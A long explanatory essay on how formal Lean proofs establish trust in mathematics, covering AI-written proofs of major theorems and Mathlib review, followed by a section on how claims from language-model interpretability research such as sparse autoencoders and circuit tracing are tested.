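If two people define the same object separately, someone can try to prove in Lean that the definitions agree. Another public project defines 14 sporadic groups as sets of permutations and formally proves their size and simplicity. Twelve of them are also in Höhn's catalogue, which mostly constructs groups from codes, lattices and other geometric objects. Höhn suggests connecting the two collections through isomorphisms, which would show that each pair of definitions describes the same group. Similar proofs for Axiom's definitions would be strong evidence that they are right, because a mistake in a permutation is unlikely to match a mistake in a lattice. But these proofs would not catch a mistake that both people made, such as forgetting that ℕ contains zero.

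Proving that two formal statements of a theorem are equivalent may reveal little about whether they mean the same thing. The mathematicians who wrote Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis knew of an independent one from 2020, but *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* says they did not try to prove the two equivalent. In 2025 a proof of equivalence would have been a good test. Now that the hypothesis is a theorem, such a proof could show nothing, since any two true statements imply each other, even the Riemann hypothesis and "2 + 2 = 4". A better test would be to prove that the two versions of the zeta function have the same value at every input except 1.

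### Is a proof evidence for its own definitions?

Buzzard remarked that by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement of Axiom's classification is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument can rule out many possible mistakes, although it sounds circular.

Suppose the 5,600 lines define the Lyons group, one of the 26 sporadic groups, incorrectly and describe some other group instead. The real Lyons group is finite and simple, but it would be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false, and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it. The same is true for any other group that a faulty definition leaves out. The most likely mistake here is probably a wrong entry somewhere in a long construction, and an accepted proof makes such a mistake very unlikely.

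The argument fails for mistakes that make the list too long. In van Doorn's version, the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, so it stays true if we add a group that doesn't belong. At the extreme, a definition of "Lie type" that included every group would make the theorem trivial. Axiom's agents worked through the published proof at enormous length, so it is hard to believe they were proving something trivial, but one extra group could go unnoticed. To rule that out, someone has to prove separately that every group on the list is simple.

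Even then, some groups could have the wrong names. If someone had swapped the definitions of M₁₁ and M₁₂, the list would contain the same groups and the theorem would still hold. Counting elements would reveal the swap, since M₁₁ should have 7,920 and M₁₂ should have 95,040.

A theorem becomes easier to prove when its assumptions are too narrow. If a definition of "simple" were so strict that no group satisfied it, the classification of finite simple groups would be easy to prove because there would be nothing to classify. A proof is therefore good evidence against assumptions that are too broad and conclusions that are too narrow, but it is no evidence against assumptions that are too narrow or conclusions that are too broad.

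Buzzard's argument also requires good reasons to believe the intended theorem. Group theorists had such reasons for the classification long before Axiom began. For an open problem, an unexpected proof could mean either that someone has solved the problem or that the statement is easier to prove than intended. The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture also had a proof, and the right response was to distrust the statement.

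### The right theorem with a different proof

A formal proof can establish the intended theorem without confirming the proof in the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem without revealing the error in the written proof.

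They found a less obvious mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. OpenAI described its Lean code as formalizing the results in its paper. One step in the paper requires solving the equation Nφ = F, where F is a smooth function that repeats in two directions and has average zero, and N is the derivative in a fixed direction. Lemma 8.6 bounds the solution φ and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses the first m + 5.

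The two proofs control different numbers of derivatives of F. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k, and each extra derivative we control makes the bound on the waves' sizes fall by another factor of about |k|. Solving the equation uses up one such factor, and taking m derivatives of the solution uses up m more. The paper starts with m + 4 derivatives, which leaves a bound of about 1/|k|³, and this has a finite sum over the frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof starts with m + 5 and sums 1/|k|⁴. Its estimate is correct but weaker, so Lean has not checked the lemma as the paper states it. In a later estimate about pressure, the Lean version depends on a quantity that is not in the paper's bound, and it uses a different argument.

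Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs ordinary peer review. They also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People can still compare a particular lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

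Asher compared parts of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the papers it cites. One AI agent looked for differences, and a second checked its report against the papers and the code. Some intermediate results in the proof cover only Frey curves, the elliptic curves it constructs from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation, and others use different definitions from the papers. None of the differences Asher investigated showed a mistake in the papers or in the Lean code. They don't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use one of the intermediate results has to read its formal statement first.

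## How is a huge proof divided up, and does anyone end up understanding it?

Exact statements also let people share the work of writing a formal proof. Once everyone on a project has agreed on the statement of each lemma, strangers can prove different lemmas without reading each other's work, and Lean checks that the results fit together. Each contributor then needs to understand only a small part of the proof. If AI writes all the parts, perhaps no person will understand any of them.

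### Blueprints

A blueprint starts as an ordinary mathematical text. Its writers break the proof into definitions and lemmas small enough for one person to formalize, and note which earlier items each one uses. A program turns these notes into a dependency graph, a diagram with one node per item and an arrow from each item to those that use it. Colours show which items are finished and which are ready to start.

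The following Lean project has three items and proves that n(n + 1) is always even:

```
lemma even_or_next (n : ℕ) : Even n ∨ Even (n + 1) := sorry
lemma even_product (a b : ℕ) (h : Even a ∨ Even b) : Even (a * b) := sorry
theorem main_result (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) :=
  even_product n (n + 1) (even_or_next n)
```

The first lemma states that n or n + 1 is even (∨ means "or"). The second states that a product is even if one of its factors is. Neither has a proof yet, only the placeholder "sorry", but the last line derives the theorem from them. It applies the second lemma to n and n + 1, and uses the first to supply the condition h. One person can write this line while two others prove the lemmas.

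Each time someone proposes a change, a server rebuilds the project. Suppose a contributor can prove `even_product` only when a is greater than 10, and adds that condition to the lemma. The lemma's new proof is correct, but the theorem that uses the lemma no longer compiles, because the theorem's proof never shows that n is greater than 10. The rebuild fails at that line, so the other contributors see the problem before they accept the change.

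In Hardwig's chain of five people, the conclusion could fail because two of them meant slightly different things by the same statement. In a Lean project, the statement exists only once, and everyone's code refers to it. Topaz (2024), in *What formalized mathematics is all about*, describes a formal library as consistent at all times across all its parts. Project leaders therefore don't have to know or trust their contributors, but they do have to get the plan right, because if a lemma in the blueprint is false, everything that uses it will still compile. The mistake may go unnoticed until someone tries to replace the lemma's "sorry" with a proof.

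One such project formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend proved many of the lemmas. The foundation then held a two-week workshop for 57 young researchers in June 2025. Participants spent five full days on the remaining goals, and Alex Kontorovich, who had designed the blueprint, added the last step.

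### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Mathematicians started several of the early Lean projects to show what Lean could do. But Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment to find out whether one of his own proofs was right. Scholze and Dustin Clausen had been rebuilding parts of topology so that algebraic methods would work better there. To include the real numbers, they needed a theorem about what they called liquid vector spaces.

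In his December 2020 proposal, Scholze wrote that this might be his most important theorem so far. He had struggled with the proof for much of 2019 and still had some doubts about it. Study groups around the world were reading his work with Clausen, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before this proof.

Johan Commelin led the project, with Adam Topaz and more than fifteen others, and Scholze answered their questions. By the end of May 2021 they had checked the part he was unsure about, and they finished checking the full theorem on 14 July 2022. They had to correct some details but found no serious mistake.

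Scholze also learned why his proof worked. The theorem involves an unusual way of measuring size, in which the pair (x, y) has size |x|^p + |y|^p for some p less than 1. If p is 1/2, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), has size √2. So the points of size at most 1 do not form a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Many standard tools work only for convex sets.

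The proof avoids this difficulty by replacing the real numbers with certain series whose coefficients are whole numbers. Scholze knew that this worked but not why. The team had to formalize a lot of convex geometry for one lemma, and this made him realize that the replacement turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

Commelin also found a way to simplify the proof. The written version used the Breen–Deligne resolution, and proving that this exists takes advanced topology, but a much simpler object with only some of the same properties was enough. These discoveries came from people who had to study the proof closely to write it in Lean. Scholze could not have learned them from the kernel's acceptance alone.

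### The Equational Theories Project

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in September 2024, divided up a very different kind of problem. The problem consisted of millions of small questions about an operation ◇ that combines any two elements of a set into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project took 4,694 laws in which ◇ appears at most four times and asked whether each one implies each of the others. That makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, possible implications.

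For example, x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), as rock, paper, scissors shows. Let x ◇ y be the winner of x against y, and let x ◇ x be x. The order of the players makes no difference, so the first law holds. The second law fails because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors, but rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock.

Computers refuted most of the false implications by searching through small tables like this one. Automated provers, programs that look for proofs without human help, established many of the true ones. Mathematicians worked on the remaining cases, some of which needed infinite counterexamples that no search through finite tables could find. The participants also saved work by combining results, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. They needed to prove only about 10,700 implications directly and refute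 about 587,000.

Lean checked every answer, so nobody had to judge whether a contributor or a program was reliable. According to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, the project was completed in December 2025. About 37% of the implications are true. Few people will ever want to know more than a handful of these implications, but the constructions that mathematicians invented for the hardest cases can be useful elsewhere.

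### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard received about £934,000 for a five-year project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The project aimed only to derive the theorem from results known in the 1980s. In August 2026 an internal Claude model at Anthropic wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem in eleven days. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that people wrote only the theorem's one-line statement. The proof has about 13 million lines, compared with about 2.5 million in Mathlib.

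Other projects would find it hard to build on this code. Anthropic says it is much longer than necessary and unsuitable for Mathlib. It proves many background results only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. Compiling it takes about five and a half hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and running Comparator on it takes another 15 hours. Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and carried on with his own project, which formalizes a more modern proof.

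Buzzard and his collaborators have to learn the proof well enough to decide how to state its parts, as Scholze's team did, whereas no person had to learn any of Anthropic's proof.

### Mathlib's reviewers

A lemma in a single project needs a correct statement and a proof that compiles, but a lemma in Mathlib also has to be useful to people whose projects don't exist yet. A contributor proposes a change in public, and servers rebuild the library and run programs that check for style faults and missing documentation. Reviewers then ask whether Mathlib already has the result under another name, whether the definitions will be convenient to use, and whether the result holds more generally. The contributor often has to revise the code several times before one of a small group of maintainers accepts it.

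The theorem that two even numbers have an even sum shows what reviewers mean by generality. Mathlib's version covers any set with an addition where order and grouping don't change the result, so people can apply it to polynomials and matrices as well as whole numbers without proving it again.

A library written by many people needs this kind of care. In a 2020 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard quoted the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, who had called it an unsolved social puzzle how a library could have many contributors and stay well organised. Existing libraries were either untidy or had few contributors. Mathlib has stayed tidy with many contributors through review, but this makes its growth depend on how much time a few experts have.

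AI has made writing the code much faster, but reviewing it is as slow as before. At the average pace Mathlib has grown since July 2017, its reviewers would need about 47 years to deal with 13 million lines, the amount Claude wrote in eleven days. A five-million-dollar donation in 2025 helped set up the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, but no plausible number of new reviewers would close that gap.

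In Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that Axiom used, AI systems review the code against published criteria to try to get around the problem. People decide only which mathematics the library should cover. This could work well for catching duplicates and missing documentation. It is less clear that AI reviewers can tell which definition will be most useful to mathematicians in ten years, and human reviewers often find that hard too.

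### Should mathematicians formalize everything now?

Some people think Mathlib's pace is now far too slow. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes using AI to formalize a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours. A well-known theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations took his group about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. In April he had not expected to be able to formalize his own papers by the end of the year.

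Asher supports a proposal by Jared Duker Lichtman to formalize all known mathematics in one coordinated project. Lichtman estimates this would take around 10 billion lines of Lean, about 4,000 times the size of Mathlib. The main argument for starting now is that AI will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and a computer can fully check a new result only if the older mathematics it depends on has also been formalized.

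OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem of Paul Erdős about points in the plane, is short but relies on class field theory, which was missing from Mathlib. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million. At present each group formalizes such background for itself, in incompatible forms. Asher would rather do this work once, for everyone.

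Avigad and colleagues also want to formalize nearly all of mathematics, and they think most of it could be done within three years, according to Alonso (2026) in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*. They object to doing it as fast as possible. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable mainly for what people can build on it, and they expect Anthropic's to have little lasting use. They fear that a huge library of poor code would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make a later attempt harder. They would rather have no formalization than a bad one. Among other conditions, they ask for public review, libraries that people manage, and a non-profit platform under mathematicians' control.

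Both sides, including Asher, want much the same library, one that would define each concept once, link each statement to the literature and belong to no single company. They disagree about whether accepting rough code helps to build it. Avigad and colleagues consider it counterproductive to accept bad code and fix it later, and they can point to the sphere-packing code that its would-be users threw away. But AI has become better at fixing code. In November 2026 a group at Anthropic took only days to rewrite the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 76,000 lines.

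That rewrite supports the case for speed less than it seems to, because the group only had to preserve five theorems. A shared library also needs definitions that suit theorems nobody has formalized yet. And if good formal code is becoming easier to produce every month, waiting does less harm, except where someone needs the result now.

Some people need results now. Avigad and colleagues agree that Lean's check was important for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because the written version is mostly incomprehensible. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses formal proofs as "checkpoints" while writing long papers. Once one part of the argument has been checked, authors can take bigger risks with the next. Neither use requires a permanent library, so mathematicians can keep such code out of Mathlib and hold Mathlib to a higher standard.

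### What proofs are for

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, thought that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes his remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

Thurston had learned this from his own career, as he explained in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most other people had left the subject. They believed he was solving the problems that remained, and his papers gave results without explaining the thinking behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into explaining his ideas, and many people joined in.

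Formalization can serve Thurston's aim when people do it themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), the Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio argues that formalizing mathematics helps us understand it and that the code records this understanding. Taylor agrees that work at Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because the author has to find the best way to state and prove it. Taylor has AI write the code when the only goal is to find out whether a theorem is correct.

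In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis went further and argued that reading is also what makes people trust a proof. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, look for mistakes, explain it in their own words, generalize it and use it in other work. A formal proof of a computer program is too long and dull for anyone to work through like this, so the three expected such proofs to inspire little confidence.

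Two of them, DeMillo and Lipton, have now applied the argument to AI. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 papers as pollution, because producing a proof now takes almost no effort while human attention is as limited as ever. They doubt that the formal definitions are right and that the checkers are sound. They also argue that even a flawless proof is useless if nobody can read it, since it conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They predicted that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". Their paper is dated 18 November 2026, two days before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

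### Trust without readers

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof before anyone could explain it. Mathematicians came to trust the theorem within about a day, although nobody had read the whole proof, taught it or generalized it. This refutes the prediction and is hard to reconcile with the 1979 argument as it stands.

They could do so partly because people had spent years reading and reusing the tools and definitions that many proofs share. Experts had studied Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and used it in other proofs. Thousands of people had used Lean's kernel, and some had recently tried hard to break it. The social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described did take place, but people applied it to these tools and definitions rather than to the proof itself.

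DeMillo and Lipton warn that this concentrates the risk. If one false lemma entered a shared library, someone could use it to prove anything, which they call a "Single Point of Collapse". That is logically correct, but a false lemma could get in only through a bad axiom or a bug in the checker. A badly chosen definition wouldn't let one in, because it changes what a theorem means without making any contradiction provable. Once a bug is fixed, people can recheck the library, and any false lemma that relied on the bug would fail.

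Their claim that an unread proof is useless is also too strong. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and proved that it is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that Miller needed. We can now rely on Miller's test without understanding why the hypothesis holds.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take a stricter version of Thurston's side. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code does not qualify. Teller's reply to Tymoczko about the four-colour theorem applies here too, since we can separate what makes something a proof from what makes it easy to check or learn from. But whether we call the code a proof has practical effects. If mathematicians give all the credit to whoever first proves a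 theorem, nobody has much reason to spend years explaining a proof that a machine found.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that the profession should give more credit for "digesting" proofs, which includes explaining them and recording the false starts. The slowest stage is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof" and making it part of the standard toolkit. Tao considers this the stage that AI can do least to speed up.

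### Shortening the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was almost impossible to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the proof's more than 175,000 files contained any comments. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages for the written version a joke, and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also admitted that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

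Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by automatically deleting everything the final theorems did not use. This removed only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including well-established theories that Mathlib lacked.

AI systems may also write proofs in a way that makes them longer. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results human and AI proofs rely on, and found that AI tends to work up from basic tools where a person would cite a later, more established theorem. Measured by the results they relied on, two AI proofs of the same statement resembled each other nearly twice as closely as an AI proof resembled a human one.

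Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, reworked the whole argument and published two new versions on 25 November. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build it in one to two hours if Mathlib is already compiled, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. Rubinstein and Sutherland each confirmed that the compact version proves the same five theorems.

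The other version, written for human readers, has about 300,000 lines and extensive documentation. Length was only part of what made the original hard to understand, and this version is four times as long as the compact one because readers need explanations, clear structure and steps that are not too large.

### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People began to explain the proof as soon as it came out. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is a blueprint written after the proof. It divides the argument into 14 components and links 107 of the roughly 1.5 million formal definitions and theorems to an explanation. It also isolates a statement about prime numbers from which the Riemann hypothesis follows, so a reader can study the two halves of the proof separately.

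To see how the second half works, let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. If we add up Λ(n) for all n up to x, we get approximately x, and the zeros of the zeta function determine the error. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like x^β. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all these waves grow only like x^(1/2). The argument then runs as follows:

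1. Suppose there is a zero with β greater than 1/2. Its wave repeatedly rises far above x^(1/2) and falls far below −x^(1/2).
2. The first half of the proof supplies an upper limit. A certain weighted combination of errors of this kind stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε is as small as we like, for every x between Y and Y^(3/2). There are such intervals with Y as large as we like.
3. These intervals are long enough for the wave to peak many times. The weights are chosen so that the wave does not cancel out, and a standard tool called the Mellin transform separates its effect from that of the other zeros. If ε is small enough, the wave would break the limit, so the supposed zero cannot exist.
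4. The zeros are symmetrical. If there were one with real part less than 1/2, there would be another with real part greater than 1/2, which step 3 rules out. So they all have real part exactly 1/2.

Number theorists know this kind of reasoning well. The hard part is proving the upper limit in step 2. The proof does this with a chain of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. If x is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

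Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with help from three AI systems and posted it two days after the proof. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. Rubinstein calls it a work in progress and lists what remains to be written.

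Lean has checked the whole proof, so the guide's thirteen gaps mark places where people do not yet have an explanation. In a blueprint, by contrast, a "sorry" usually marks a step that nobody has checked yet.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard on the proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the ideas would take years. Mathematicians are interested in the proof, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by Jack Thorne (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), a short derivation that draws on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz states that it does not derive the arithmetic bound on which everything else depends.

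## How are claims about a model's internals checked today?

Researchers must rely on experiments to check their explanations of language models, because they have no reference like the Lean-checked code that people can use to check each step of an explanation of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Since 2025, researchers have found that wrong or empty explanations can also pass several popular tests.

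### Features from sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find these directions. It approximates an activation x, a list of n numbers, as a sum:

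x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each z is zero or positive and gives the strength of one feature. The number of features m is often 32 or more times n. The autoencoder computes the strengths as z = f(Wx + c), where f typically turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

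‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can write x as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. The formula does not show whether the model itself treats (3, 4) as one concept or two.

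Researchers commonly check the reconstruction with explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. They also put x̂ into the model in place of x and see how much worse it predicts text. Let L be the model's normal prediction error, L₁ the error with the reconstruction, and L₀ the error with all the activations at that point set to zero. A common faithfulness score is then

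loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L).

With invented values of 2 for L, 2.5 for L₁ and 12 for L₀, the score is 95%. Such a high score can be misleading, because setting activations to zero does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

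Steering tests whether a feature has the effect its label suggests. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says about the bridge, but weaker evidence that the model uses the feature at its normal strength.

### Features in random networks

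Most features also get a written description, usually from an AI, and a score for how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models, with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, with copies whose weights were random. In many settings, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The scores fell to nearly chance only when the researchers replaced each input word with new random noise every time it appeared.

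A random network still passes on some information about which word it received. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a single word, such as "of", and the description "active on the word 'of'" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained models and random copies when they measured how many different words activated each feature. This number grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few words. Training had therefore changed the features in a way that the usual score could not detect.

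Random copies of the smallest models did score noticeably lower than the trained originals, and an earlier Anthropic study had found that the scores distinguished trained from random networks with a single layer. But the gap narrowed as models grew, and researchers mostly want to use the method on large models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models but kept part of the autoencoder random. In one version the directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only a limited distance from them. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On how precisely researchers could edit facts with their features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

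The limit on movement is fairly loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was perpendicular to its starting value. Some of these "random" autoencoders may therefore have learned more than their name suggests.

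Korznikov and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. They invented 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, mixed about 20 at a time into artificial activations, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. Three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. The features they missed were the rare ones, and a dangerous behaviour could well depend on one of those.

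Another simple check is to repeat the training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting values. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. They concluded that such features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

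In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for running many statistical tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability needs similar statistical reform. They say researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against a definite alternative, such as a random network. Some newer work includes comparisons of this kind. Tigges and colleagues, for example, compared the neurons they studied with random directions.

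### From features to circuits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that features alone do not show how a model's parts interact across layers. Researchers therefore also look for circuits. They test a proposed circuit mainly by ablation, which switches off a part, and patching, which replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different text.

An attribution graph is a diagram of such a circuit for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a replacement model that uses easily described features in place of the original's neurons. Each node of the graph is an active feature, an input word or a possible output, and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from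 "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

This works only as well as the replacement model matches the original. In one 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. For each graph, the researchers therefore add a correction at every step where the two models differ, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on the graph's prompt. But neither the corrections nor the copied attention patterns are explained, so the outputs can match perfectly even when much of the computation remains unexplained.

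Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases in the paper are successes, and the researchers said that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

### One claim, from hypothesis to intervention

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they plan to do harm. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model got all of them right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give, when each question began with a statement of harmful intent.

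The drop could have had several causes. The model might have identified the wrong answer as correct in a harmful context, or the parts that normally find the right option might have stopped detecting it. Goel and colleagues tested such possibilities before settling on a cause in the model's attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier words. It computes a list of numbers q, the query, for the current position and a list k, the key, for each earlier position, and the score q · k determines how much it copies from that position.

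If q is a sum of features aᵢuᵢ and k is a sum of features bⱼvⱼ, where u and v are directions and a and b are strengths, then

q · k = the sum of aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ) over all pairs i, j.

The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution for each pair of features. Goel and colleagues found that a "refusal" feature in the query, paired with "harm" features in the key, lowered the score of the correct option. As an invented example, suppose the correct option normally scores 4 and the wrong option scores 1. If the refusal and harm features contribute −5 to the correct option, its score falls to −1 and the head copies from the wrong option.

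If this hypothesis is right, weakening the refusal feature should make aᵢ smaller, which should shrink the negative contribution and bring back the correct answers. Steering against that one feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%.

The result is strong evidence that the refusal feature causes most of the errors, but weaker evidence that it does so through attention. The feature can affect other parts of the model too, so a model with a weaker tendency to refuse might answer correctly for other reasons. A more specific test would remove the contribution of the refusal and harm features only inside those attention heads. Goel and colleagues asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like work presented at a lab meeting.

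### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

When a circuit passes its tests, other circuits may pass them equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

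They judged each circuit by its circuit error. If g(x) is the network's output for input x and S(x) is the output of the circuit with everything else removed, then

circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs with S(x) = g(x)) / (number of inputs).

A circuit that agrees with the network on 97 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.03. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits with an error of zero. For each circuit, they then found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations.

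Many of these interpretations contradict each other. For example, one interpretation could be that the network computes XOR as "a or b, but not both", which requires a step that detects "both". Another could be that it computes XOR as "a without b, or b without a", which has no such step.

They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm first and looking for places where the network might carry it out. A place counted as a match only if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So passing an intervention test perfectly did not show which algorithm the network used.

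As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer interpretations too. But a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

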